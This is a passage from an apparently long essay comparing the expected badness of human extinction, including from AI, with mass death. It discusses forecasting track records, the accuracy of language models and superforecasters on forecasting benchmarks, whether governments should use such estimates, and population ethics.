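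If the two sample values, 0.3 and 5.4 percent, were forecasts that the same event would happen by 2050, and it didn't, their Brier scores would be 0.000009 and 0.002916, a difference of about 0.003. By comparison, a forecaster who gives the eventual winner of an election a 70 percent chance instead of 60 improves her score by 0.07.

One quiet period is just as weak as evidence. The lower forecast gave a 99.7 percent chance of no event and the higher one gave 94.6 percent, so a quiet period favours the lower forecast by 0.997 / 0.946, or about 1.054 to 1. Reaching 20 to 1 would take about 57 independent quiet periods of 24 years each, or nearly 1,400 years, and the risk would have to stay the same throughout.

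If the event happened, it would favour the higher forecast by 18 to 1, enough to offset the evidence from about 55 periods without it. Survivors of mass death could in principle make this correction, but extinction would leave nobody to make it. Forecasters who overestimate the risk of extinction therefore lose a few points each time a deadline passes, but they can never lose points for underestimating it.

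### Track records on rare events

Forecasters could still build up a record on other unlikely events, but Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, doubt that this would help. In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology and reissued in September 2026, they imagine two forecasters, F and G, who predict events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. F knows the true probability of every event and reports it. G does the same but never goes below 1 percent, so she overstates the probability of a one-in-a-million event by a factor of 10,000.

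Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts for F to have a 95 percent chance of outscoring G on the Brier score. On the logarithmic score, which penalises forecasters by the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, it would take about a hundred million. They conclude that no track record could show that a forecaster overestimates rare events.

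This goes too far, because F and G answer different questions in the thought experiment, and luck in which questions each gets outweighs the small difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, their scores would be identical whenever the true probability was above 1 percent. About 100,000 questions would then be enough under either rule, and only about 1,000 of them would need to concern events with a probability below 1 percent. Asking that many questions about unlikely events would be a large but feasible project.

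It would be harder to show that the skill carries over to extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine an excellent election forecaster who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Her record on elections gives us little reason to believe her. Similarly, a long record of forecasting rare bankruptcies or earthquakes might give us little reason to trust someone's forecast of extinction from AI.

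They also suspect that scoring rules push estimates upwards. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to someone who assigned zero probability to an event that then happens, so they argue that an uncertain forecaster should report the higher end of her range. But under a proper scoring rule, her best report is the average of her range, weighted by how plausible she finds each value. That average is also the correct number for calculating expected deaths.

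### The tournament's first results

The 2022 tournament included short-term questions so that its organisers could compare participants' accuracy with their views on long-term risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, published in September 2025, covers the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, which dealt with AI, nuclear weapons, bioweapons and climate technology.

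Experts answering questions in their own fields were about as accurate as superforecasters. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Experts and superforecasters both did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But the Forecasting Research Institute found that individual participants didn't beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The formulas did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. A formula that always predicts no change would also put the chance of extinction at zero, and its good record on these questions would be no reason to believe that estimate.

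Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students in which AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
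| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The Olympiad result favours the experts by 3.7 to 1. If the four results were independent, together they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four rose with the general pace of AI progress, so the real figure must be much lower.

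The experts may also have done better on AI simply because they expected more from technology. That expectation made their forecasts about climate technology less accurate than the superforecasters'. The experts' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost 7.50 dollars a kilogram, while the experts had expected 3.50 and the superforecasters 4.50.

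The AI results weaken one of the superforecasters' reasons for thinking extinction unlikely, which was that human-level AI might not arrive soon. They don't help settle whether such an AI would try to kill everyone or be able to.

The correlation between short-range accuracy and views on long-term risk was also near zero for each risk separately, and none of the results was statistically significant. But with only 38 questions, luck can strongly affect measured accuracy, particularly when several questions depend on the same trend, so a modest correlation could have gone unnoticed. *Is It So Much to Ask* (Dickens, 2025) cites a literature review by Luke Muehlhauser that found no good data on whether people who are good at short-range forecasts are also good at long-range ones.

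The next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he doesn't, the result will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1.

### How well language models forecast

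The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares language models with superforecasters on questions about data series, such as share prices, and questions from prediction platforms. In October 2025 the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model, and 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). The institute expected the models to catch up in late 2026.

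*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reported that several AI systems probably matched superforecasters on that benchmark. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines several models' forecasts. It was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were close behind.

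The institute claims that it can't statistically distinguish these systems from superforecasters, which is weaker than showing that they are equally good. If Cassi's system were as accurate as the superforecasters, chance would produce a result at least this unfavourable to it 41 percent of the time. For the xAI and Google DeepMind systems, the figure was about 15 percent. Systems slightly worse than the superforecasters could easily produce the same results. The superforecasters last made forecasts in 2024, so the institute also had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. It planned a new round with them for autumn 2026.

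Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim that AI has matched superforecasters. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but some of its objections are strong. The superforecasters in 2024 rarely updated their forecasts and worked largely alone, although teams usually do better. GPT-4.5's forecasts also had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown, so it may have done little more than copy them. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimated in July that the best humans were still slightly ahead and that AI would catch up in about six months.

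Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared ForecastBench's 527 entrants with the market prices they had been given. Among those with enough resolved questions, 442 did worse than the price, and none beat it by more than luck could explain. The two that came closest were a Cassi system and the superforecasters' median, so humans have not shown they can beat the market on these questions either. Forecasters have no useful market price to copy for extinction, because nobody could collect on a winning bet that it would happen.

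ForecastBench is also limited because it scores only yes-or-no questions. Suppose two models each give a 40 percent chance that an outbreak will exceed 1,000 cases, but the first model's worst case is 5,000 cases and the second's is 5 million. If the outbreak ends at 800 cases, both models get the same Brier score on that question, 0.16.

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, used a score that reflects this difference, the continuous ranked probability score, which in effect adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold. They asked up to 30 models to estimate a range of possible values for the outcome, from the 10th percentile to the 90th. They then measured the correlation between a model's general capability and its accuracy, where a positive number means that more capable models did better.

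| What the models forecast | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Simulated strategy game, shortest range | +0.67 |
| Simulated strategy game, longest range | −0.42 |
| Simulated epidemics, with accelerating growth and then a fall | −0.62 |
| Simulated steady growth, then a fall | +0.61 |
| COVID-19 cases | −0.54 |
| US house prices before the crash | −0.67 |
| Prices during hyperinflation | −0.59 |
| US measles cases, two weeks ahead | +0.64 |
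| US measles cases, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |

In forecasts about strategy games, more capable models were better at spotting accelerating growth, but they extended it too far. Their high-end estimates rose with the trend while their low-end estimates barely moved, so they made very large errors when growth stopped. On yes-or-no questions about the same games, more capable models did better, with a correlation of +0.45 between capability and performance.

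Merrill and colleagues chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation data because they knew that growth had ended, so those results can't show how often models would fail in practice. The measles result is stronger evidence because it covers every season from 1928 to 1962. Telling the models what they were forecasting turned the COVID-19 correlation positive but made no difference for hyperinflation. When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast prices in 1980s Brazil, it mentioned that a currency reform might end the inflation but still followed the trend, and its middle estimate was about seven million times too high.

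This could be a problem for AIRO, since the chance that AI causes mass death by 2050 depends partly on how long AI's rapid progress continues. If AIRO's models extend that progress too far, their estimates will be too high. But they estimate the probability of an event rather than a future quantity, and they are newer than the models in the study, so nobody knows whether they make the same mistake. ForecastBench can't settle this either, because success on short-range questions is weak evidence of accuracy about 2050.

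### Whether governments should use the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore estimates of extinction risk from AI. They see only three ways for a forecaster to persuade a sceptic. The first is induction from similar past events, which works for car insurers because using a different set of records might change their estimates by only about 20 percent. For AI, people have used the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution as comparisons, but Narayanan and Kapoor object that neither shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

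A forecaster could instead deduce the risk from a trusted theory. This partly works for asteroids, whose motion follows known physics, but there is no comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop. Some researchers have tried to predict when human-level AI will arrive by estimating how much computation the brain performs. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions behind this much less certain than those in asteroid models. Even a correct date wouldn't show whether people would lose control of the AI.

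That leaves personal judgment, but forecasters have no track record on events like this one to support theirs. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the reasons participants gave in the 2022 tournament and found speculation much like anyone else's. They suspect the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to work on it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting.

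Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection is that it isn't legitimate for a liberal democracy to restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In their view, a government that bans companies from releasing AI models openly, for example, owes those companies an explanation, and citing a forecast of 3 percent doesn't provide one. They don't object to researchers or companies using such forecasts. In the preface to the 2026 reissue, they add that they don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone, and that Narayanan himself advises the LEAP panel.

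The argument is weaker for mass death from all causes. Records exist of smaller wars and epidemics, though researchers disagree about how to extrapolate from them. A government could cite past pandemics to justify preparing for one that kills a tenth of humanity, without relying on intuitions about extinction.

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that people who refuse to give numbers still make forecasts. When Narayanan and Kapoor discuss policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, they don't say how small "negligible" is, so different readers will assume very different figures. Hickman worked for Metaculus, and before that for the Forecasting Research Institute, but this doesn't affect whether the argument is sound.

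Every decision about a risk implies a limit on its probability. Suppose a $1 billion safety measure would certainly prevent a disaster that would do $100 trillion of damage. A government that rejects the measure purely because of its cost is acting as if the chance of disaster were below 1 in 100,000. Officials may never write that number down, but they still have to judge whether the risk is above or below it. This is often easier than deciding whether the risk is 0.3 or 5.4 percent, both of which are far above the limit here.

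Narayanan and Kapoor could accept all this and still say that the government must justify its judgment to the people who bear the burden. They recommend policies that would be worthwhile whether the risk was high or negligible. In a comment on their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander pointed out that uncertainty applies in both directions. If nobody can estimate the risk, it's hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident in their claim that restricting AI would probably increase it. A government that wants policies to work across the whole range of estimates also has to ask how those policies would perform if the risk were 10 percent.

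Another commenter, Malcolm Sharpe, argued that a government also needs to know how much a policy would change the risk. For climate change, it can compare a policy with a future in which nobody tries to cut emissions. AI has no such clear baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable partly to sell them. Even a perfect forecast of the total risk wouldn't show how much a new safety law would reduce it.

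Hickman also defends forecasts as a way to follow changing evidence. On 15 December 2021, Metaculus gave a 34 percent chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The figure was 45 percent on 28 January and reached 70 percent on 11 February, two weeks before the invasion, while some news outlets were still publishing articles that predicted no invasion. One successful example doesn't prove much, and Russia's troop movements gave forecasters far better evidence than they are likely to have about extinction. Still, the example shows that a forecast can be useful even when there are few similar past events.

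Evidence about the risk of extinction from AI would have to come from smaller events that might happen first. Hickman imagines one person who puts the risk at 1 in 1 million and another who puts it at 10 percent. The first thinks there is a 1 percent chance that an AI-enabled cyberattack will shut down the US power grid for a day, and the second thinks the chance is 80 percent. If the attack happens, the first person's estimate of the extinction risk rises to 1 in 1,000 and the second's to 10.2 percent.

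The first person's numbers are inconsistent. A 1 percent chance of revising the estimate to 1 in 1,000 implies a total risk of at least 1 in 100,000, ten times the original estimate of 1 in a million. With a 1 percent chance of revision, the original estimate could rise to at most 1 in 10,000. This mistake supports Hickman's case for using numbers, since nobody could have found it if the person had only called the risk "negligible".

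With that correction, whether the attack happened would be useful evidence for an outsider who trusted both people equally and so put the risk at 5 percent. If it happened, the outsider should trust the second person 80 times as much as the first, which would raise the estimate to about 10 percent. If it didn't, the estimate would fall to about 1.5 percent.

Harford suggests that we might learn something about larger risks from observable losses of money and life, which is one reason AIRO forecasts small disasters as well as large ones. But a small disaster can help settle the dispute between sceptics and worried experts only if they disagree about how likely it is. In the institute's 2023 project, the two groups made similar predictions for the next few years, so most of what happened in those years would have favoured neither side.

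## How much worse extinction is than mass death

People who accept both sample figures, 0.3 percent for extinction and 5.4 percent for mass death, can still disagree about which risk matters more, because they may differ greatly in how much they value the generations that extinction would prevent.

### The break-even point

On present lives alone, mass death weighs more, with at least 42 million expected deaths against 25 million from extinction. To include later generations, let F be the value of the future that extinction would destroy, measured in present populations, so F = 1 means that losing the future is as bad as the deaths of 8.2 billion people. If humanity recovers fully from mass death, the expected losses are

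extinction: 0.003 × (1 + F)

mass death with survivors: 0.051 × s.

Extinction is the greater expected loss when the first figure exceeds the second. Dividing both by 0.003 gives 1 + F > 17s, and therefore

F > 17s − 1.

The table converts F into lives, then into the number of years that many births would take at today's rate of about 130 million a year.

| Severity of mass death, s | F at break-even | Future lives | Years of births |
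|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7 | 5.7 billion | 44 |
| 30% | 4.1 | 34 billion | 260 |
| 50% | 7.5 | 62 billion | 470 |
| 90% | 14.3 | 117 billion | 900 |

Even if mass death killed nearly everyone, the required F would stay below 16, or about 1,000 years of births. So someone who counts future lives equally with present ones, and expects at least another thousand years of births, should consider extinction the greater risk however severe the mass death, even if they don't believe humans will settle space.

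The formula treats a life that never begins as equal to a death, although someone who dies at 40 has already had about half a life. Counting lost years instead would make extinction look worse, while counting the suffering of survivors would make mass death look worse. The formula also requires s to be the average severity of the disasters the forecaster has in mind, and the future after recovery to be as large and as good as it would have been without the disaster. This last assumption is the most doubtful.

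The ratio of 17 depends entirely on the sample values. The public's extinction estimates fell sharply when the question used odds instead of percentages, and nobody knows how far the superforecasters' estimates would fall if they were asked the same way. If the true risk of extinction were 0.003 percent instead of 0.3 percent and the risk of mass death were unchanged, the ratio would be about 1,800. F would then have to be nearly 180 at the lowest severity, or about 11,000 years of births.

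### Parfit's comparison

The best-known argument for a large F is in *Reasons and Persons*, where the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of people, and one that kills 100 percent. He expected most people to think the greater difference is between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

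With today's population, the first difference is about 8.1 billion deaths and the second is 82 million. Measured as multiples of the present population, the losses are 0.99 and 0.01 + F, so Parfit is right if F is above 0.98. At the same severity, the break-even formula would require an F of 15.8, because it also accounts for how much likelier mass death is. So someone can agree with Parfit that extinction would be far worse and still think mass death is the greater risk.

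Parfit put F much higher than either number. The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If civilisation's whole possible history were a day, he wrote, everything so far would have taken a fraction of a second. Matthew Rendall of the University of Nottingham cites an estimate that killing everyone would be about a million times worse than killing 99 percent.

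Parfit thought two very different groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of happiness, would regret the happy lives that extinction would prevent. The second group sees little value in the mere sum of happiness but cares about science, the arts and progress towards a just world, and the highest achievements in these areas probably lie in the future. Someone in this group could give F a high value without thinking that it is better for more people to exist.

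### What people say when asked

Parfit was right about most people. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested his prediction by asking participants to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, an unspecified catastrophe that kills 80 percent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. They used 80 percent instead of 99 to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked the outcomes in that order then chose whether the difference was greater between the first and second or between the second and third. The researchers counted those who chose the second and third as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

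Some participants saw altered versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. In a third, participants were reminded that humanity could recover from losing 80 percent of its members and have a long future. In the last, they were told that humanity would have a very long future without war, crime or depression, and that it would return to its original size if 80 percent died.

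| Version | British public (1,251 people) | US public (855) | Oxford students (196) | People devoted to reducing existential risk (71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not tested | not tested |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | not tested | not tested |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | not tested | not tested |
| Wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

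These percentages leave out people who ranked the outcomes in another order. They made up 17 percent of the British participants given the basic version and 34 percent of the Oxford students. The effect of the sterility version in the United States was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people concentrate on the immediate deaths and neglect what comes after. The zebra and sterility results fit this well, since both versions make the victims' deaths less vivid or remove them. The other two results are harder to interpret, because those versions also told participants that recovery was possible or certain. Someone who greatly values future people can still consistently say that the first difference is greater if she expects the death of 80 percent of humanity to ruin at least half of humanity's future. The basic version didn't ask participants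 what they expected to happen to the survivors.

In a separate sample of 183 Americans, 78 percent said extinction would be bad. The better they expected the future to be, the worse they thought extinction was, with a correlation of 0.51.

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* that people's priorities are harder to shift. In one of their US surveys, 63 percent of 185 people agreed that reducing extinction risk should be society's very highest priority. Another 251 people ranked it against seven other issues, and it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American in the first survey put the chance of extinction within 100 years at 5 percent, but said it would have to be 30 percent to deserve top priority. For 143 people in China, the medians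 were 15 and 40 percent.

A 30 percent chance of extinction means about 2.5 billion expected deaths among people alive today, so neglect of future generations can't fully explain such a high threshold. Perhaps some participants doubted that governments could do much about the risk.

The researchers then tried to change people's minds. In a group of 1,000, they asked half the people how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million would have to be to deserve top priority, before asking the same about human extinction. This lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20 to 9.5 percent, but didn't change how people would divide resources between extinction and other problems. A 10-to-15-minute lesson on expected value, tested with 568 people, lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12 to 5 percent, but didn't change their priorities either. Coleman and colleagues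 suspect that people hold these priorities fairly rigidly and don't calculate them from probabilities and stakes.

### The size of the future

Most estimates of the number of future people are far above the 16 present populations in the break-even calculation. Nick Bostrom's conservative figure, which Schubert and colleagues quote, is at least 10^16 human lives of normal length, which makes F about 1.2 million. In *The case for strong longtermism* (2021), the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our actions today. They first estimate that humanity has more than 200,000 years left if it lasts as long as a typical mammal species. They then compare estimates of how many people could live in different places, with and without conscious digital minds.

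| Where civilisation lives | Future lives without digital minds | Future lives with digital minds |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10^14 | 10^18 |
| Solar System | 10^27 | 10^30 |
| Milky Way | 10^36 | 10^45 |

The smallest number in the table is about 12,000 present populations. Greaves and MacAskill stress that expected value depends on the average over all possible futures, which a few futures with enormous populations can dominate. A 50 percent chance that no more people will ever live only halves the expected number. But if someone who expects 10 billion people per century for a million years then gives a 1 percent chance to a trillion per century for 100 million years, the expected number rises about a hundredfold.

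The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their argument leaves out space travel. It assumes a 0.1 percent chance that humanity survives until the Earth becomes uninhabitable in a billion years, with 10 billion lives per century. That possibility alone gives 10^14 expected lives. Critics object to letting such small probabilities of such large numbers of lives decide what to do, but this dispute needn't affect how the two sample risks rank, since counting a thousand years of births is enough to settle that ranking.

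The number of future people could also be small. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), David Thorstad notes that the best demographic models project a shrinking population. If births continued at today's rate for a century and then halved every century, only about 26 billion more people would ever live. F would then be about 3.2, and extinction would be the greater expected loss only if mass death killed less than a quarter of humanity.

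### Whether the unborn can lose anything

All these estimates depend on the assumption that preventing a good life from starting is a loss. On the total view in population ethics, it is a loss because each additional good life makes the world better. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone, and people who never exist are never worse off, so failing to create them harms nobody.

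F might still be above zero on a person-affecting view. People alive today want their children to have children, and many want their country, religion or work to outlast them. But F would reach the lowest break-even value, 0.7, only if losing all this were 70 percent as bad for the average person as dying. Some parents might say it was worse than dying, but an average of 70 percent seems unlikely. A strict person-affecting view therefore probably makes mass death the greater risk.

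The strict person-affecting view also permits things that seem clearly wrong. Parfit imagines an energy policy that risks a nuclear catastrophe in the distant future. A large policy affects who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations it changes which people exist. The victims of the catastrophe would never have lived under the safer policy. If their lives are worth living despite the catastrophe, the risky policy isn't worse for any of them, yet there must be some objection to it. Parfit admitted that he hadn't found the principle that explains the objection. He also thought it was defensible to hold either that causing someone to exist benefits that person or that it doesn't. If it does, even a person-affecting view can count the absence of future people as a loss of benefits.

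Some people would rather maximise average wellbeing, which makes extinction bad only if future people would have raised the average. In Parfit's counterexample, a disease makes nearly everyone sterile, and there is only enough antidote for France. Everyone has a good life, but the French have the best. They continue alone, and although they are slightly worse off than if every nation had survived, average wellbeing over the following centuries is higher. The average view therefore implies that it is better for every nation but one to disappear. It also implies that whether to have a child depends on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, since a happier past makes the child more likely to lower the average.

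Another view, which Parfit thought most people held in some form, is that extra lives have value but can add only a limited amount in any period. A low enough limit would make F small. But if suffering has no such limit, an enormous population could be worse than nobody at all even if only one person in ten billion has a bad life, because the suffering keeps adding up after the value of the good lives has reached its limit. Removing the limit brings back what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a vast population with lives barely worth living could be better than ten billion people with wonderful lives. He searched for a theory that avoids both results and didn't find one.

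Southan (2022), summarizing work by the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, points out that Greaves and MacAskill have an argument for longtermism that doesn't depend on adding lives. If many people will exist whatever we do, we can still try to improve their lives. This argument may well succeed, but it gives no reason to think extinction is worse than mass death. It might even support the opposite view, since only mass death leaves survivors whose descendants could inherit a worse world.

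The future might also be bad. Coleman and colleagues note that some ethical theories object to extinction only because of the suffering it involves. Others give most weight to preventing suffering, and F could be negative if later centuries would contain more misery than happiness. Someone who gives a 55 percent chance to a good future and a 45 percent chance to an equally bad one should cut F to a tenth of what it would be if the good future were certain. An F of 130 would then become 13, which is too low to put extinction ahead at every severity.

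### Discounting

Economists often discount future benefits, typically by several percent for each year of delay. If births continued at today's rate forever, F would be about 16 at a discount rate of 0.1 percent a year and about 1.6 at 1 percent. At 3 percent, F would be about 0.5, and mass death would weigh more even at its lowest severity.

A discount rate can reflect the chance that future benefits never arrive, for instance because humanity has died out. It can also reflect pure time preference, the view that a benefit matters less simply because it comes later. Many philosophers reject pure time preference. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, argue that the moral importance of an event doesn't depend on when it happens, and Wilkinson, in *How to neglect the long term*, lists Henry Sidgwick, Frank Ramsey and Parfit among the defenders of this position.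 Pure time preference has results that are hard to accept over long periods, since at 3 percent a year, one death today would be worse than two million deaths in 500 years.

### If the danger never passes

Thorstad's main objection is that people who think humanity faces a high risk every century should expect a short future, so by their own estimate, surviving this century gains little. This objection doesn't depend on discounting or on doubting the value of future people.

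In his simplest model, each century of human life has the same value, v, and humanity faces the same extinction risk, r, every century. The chance of surviving the first century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

V = v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …].

Multiplying the series in brackets by 1 − r gives the same series without its first term. So if S is the sum of the series, S = (1 − r) + (1 − r)S, and

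V = v × (1 − r) / r.

At a risk of 20 percent per century, the future is worth only 4 centuries. At 0.1 percent, it is worth 999.

Now suppose a policy reduces this century's risk by a fraction f and doesn't affect later risks. It raises the chance of surviving the century by f × r. Survival is worth this century plus the expected future after it, which comes to v / r, so the policy is worth

f × r × v / r = f × v.

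The value of cutting this century's extinction risk by a given proportion doesn't depend on how high the risk is. Halving it is worth half a century of human life, whether it falls from 20 to 10 percent or from 2 to 1 percent, and removing it completely is worth only one century. A higher starting risk makes each percentage point of reduction worth less. Reducing the risk by one point is worth a twentieth of a century if it starts at 20 percent, but half a century if it starts at 2 percent.

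Thorstad wants to show that reducing extinction risk may not have astronomical value. This is a different question from whether extinction is worse than mass death, but we can also use his formula to calculate F. If future people count equally, a century with 13 billion births is worth about 1.6 present populations.

| Extinction risk per century from now on | Expected further centuries | F | Extinction is the greater expected loss if mass death kills |
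|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1.6 | less than 15% |
| 20% | 4 | 6.3 | less than 43% |
| 10% | 9 | 14 | less than 90% |
| 1.2% | 82 | 130 | any share |

The last row uses the rate implied by the sample value of 0.3 percent by 2050. Thorstad's objection therefore doesn't change the ranking for someone who accepts that value and expects the risk to stay constant. It matters much more for someone who thinks the risk is low now but expects later technology to raise it to 20 percent a century.

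Thorstad also tests more generous assumptions. If the value of each century grows in proportion to the time elapsed, cutting a 20 percent risk by a tenth is worth half of the present century instead of a tenth. If value grows with the square of time, the same cut is worth 4.5 centuries, but it would be worth 49,950 if the risk were 0.2 percent. Faster growth makes the future more valuable mainly when the risk is low, because humanity is then more likely to survive to benefit from it. Even a policy that cut a 20 percent risk by a tenth in every future century would be worth only five-ninths of a century.

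### If the danger does pass

Many people who think current risk is high also expect it to fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils", in which a civilisation gains the power to destroy itself before it learns to control that power. If humanity gets through this period, it may be safe for a very long time.

Suppose the dangerous period lasts N centuries, with risk r in each. A policy that reduces the first century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of reaching safety by f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1). If the risk is 20 percent per century for two centuries, a 10 percent reduction raises that chance by 1.6 percentage points. If the later risk is 0.1 percent per century, a safe future is worth 999 centuries, so the policy is worth about 16 centuries. Thorstad's text gives 160 for this case, but his formula and table both give 16.

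| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The figures are in centuries of present value, for the same 10 percent reduction. Thorstad compares the first column to the situation of a person who has a 20 percent chance of dying on each day of a weekend, and so should take great care to survive until Monday. A person who faces the same daily risk for a year will almost certainly die whatever she does, so she might as well enjoy herself.

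He doubts that the danger will be short-lived. Pessimists think the risk is high because technology has become so powerful, and future technology will be even more powerful. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but neither explains how this would cut the risk by a factor of hundreds. International unity would help, since each country now suffers only part of the harm from a global disaster. But China and India each have more than 15 percent of the world's population, so caring about everyone would increase their concern less than sevenfold. For the United States, with about 4 percent, the increase would be about 25-fold. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids, but much less against an AI or an engineered disease that could follow people there.

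Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in more detail that a sensible society spends a growing share of its income on safety as it gets richer, because extra consumption adds less to people's lives and they have more to lose. In his economic model, this can eventually drive the risk towards zero. Thorstad replies that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, while the risks that worry pessimists most come from new technology. Safety technology can be dangerous too, since a machine that deflects asteroids from the Earth could also send one towards it. Governments also may not spend sensibly. These are good reasons to doubt that the risk will fall quickly, though Thorstad sets aside the possibility that advanced AI could end the dangerous period.

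But even a small chance that the danger will pass can be enough for pessimists to put extinction ahead of mass death. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give either a very high or a very low probability to humanity surviving for a billion years. Suppose someone is 99 percent sure that the risk will stay at 20 percent per century and gives a 1 percent chance that it will fall to 0.1 percent from now on. The expected future is 0.99 × 4 + 0.01 × 999, or about 14 centuries, and F is about 22, so extinction comes ahead of mass death at every severity.

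The same reply argues that the constant risk may be lower than people assume. The economist Nicholas Stern used 0.1 percent a year, which the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks was at least ten times too high. Humanity would last 1,000 years on average at Stern's rate, and 10,000 at a tenth of it. Someone who finds the two rates equally credible should expect 5,500 years, the same as at a constant risk of about 0.018 percent a year. This is much closer to Ng's rate than to Stern's, because uncertainty about the risk raises the expected length of the future.

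### If humanity doesn't fully recover

The assumption of full recovery is harder to defend. Suppose mass death permanently destroys a share L of the future's value. Its expected loss becomes 0.051 × (s + L × F), and extinction is the greater expected loss when

F × (1 − 17L) > 17s − 1.

If L is 3 percent, the F required at the lowest severity doubles from 0.7 to about 1.4. If L is at least 1/17 (about 5.9 percent), the left side is zero or negative and the right side is at least 0.7. Extinction then cannot be the greater expected loss, however large the future is, because mass death destroys part of the same future and is 17 times as likely.

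L is an average over the possible outcomes of mass death. It would exceed 5.9 percent if survivors had a 6 percent chance of never rebuilding, or of rebuilding under a permanent tyranny. It includes disasters whose last survivors die after 2050, since the extinction forecast doesn't cover those. Luisa Rodriguez argues that scattered survivors would probably avoid extinction, which suggests that this part of L is small. Her argument doesn't show that the recovered civilisation would be as good as ours.

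The population might also never catch up. Alexandrie and Eden (2025), in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, examined what three standard models of fertility imply about a sudden loss of life.

In the first model, social norms decide how many children people have. If half of humanity died, the survivors would have families of the usual size, and the population would always be half of what it would otherwise have been. In the second model, which follows Thomas Malthus, food and other natural resources limit the population. The survivors would have more resources each, so they would have more children until the population returned to its old limit.

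In the third model, parents weigh the pleasure of having children against the cost. When people die but factories and farms survive, wages rise, as they did after the Black Death. Higher wages make children easier to afford, but parents also lose more income when they take time off work to raise them. In Alexandrie and Eden's calibration, the second effect outweighs the first once a disaster kills more than about 13 percent of people, and the population eventually falls by a larger share than the disaster killed. They caution against relying on these particular numbers.

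Another of their results needs no calibration. If a war destroys people and capital in the same proportion, each survivor has as much capital as before. Wages stay the same, and if natural resources aren't a limit, so does family size. The population is permanently smaller by the share the war killed, so L equals s. For a war that kills 30 percent of humanity, the expected loss would be 5.1 times that from extinction, whatever F is.

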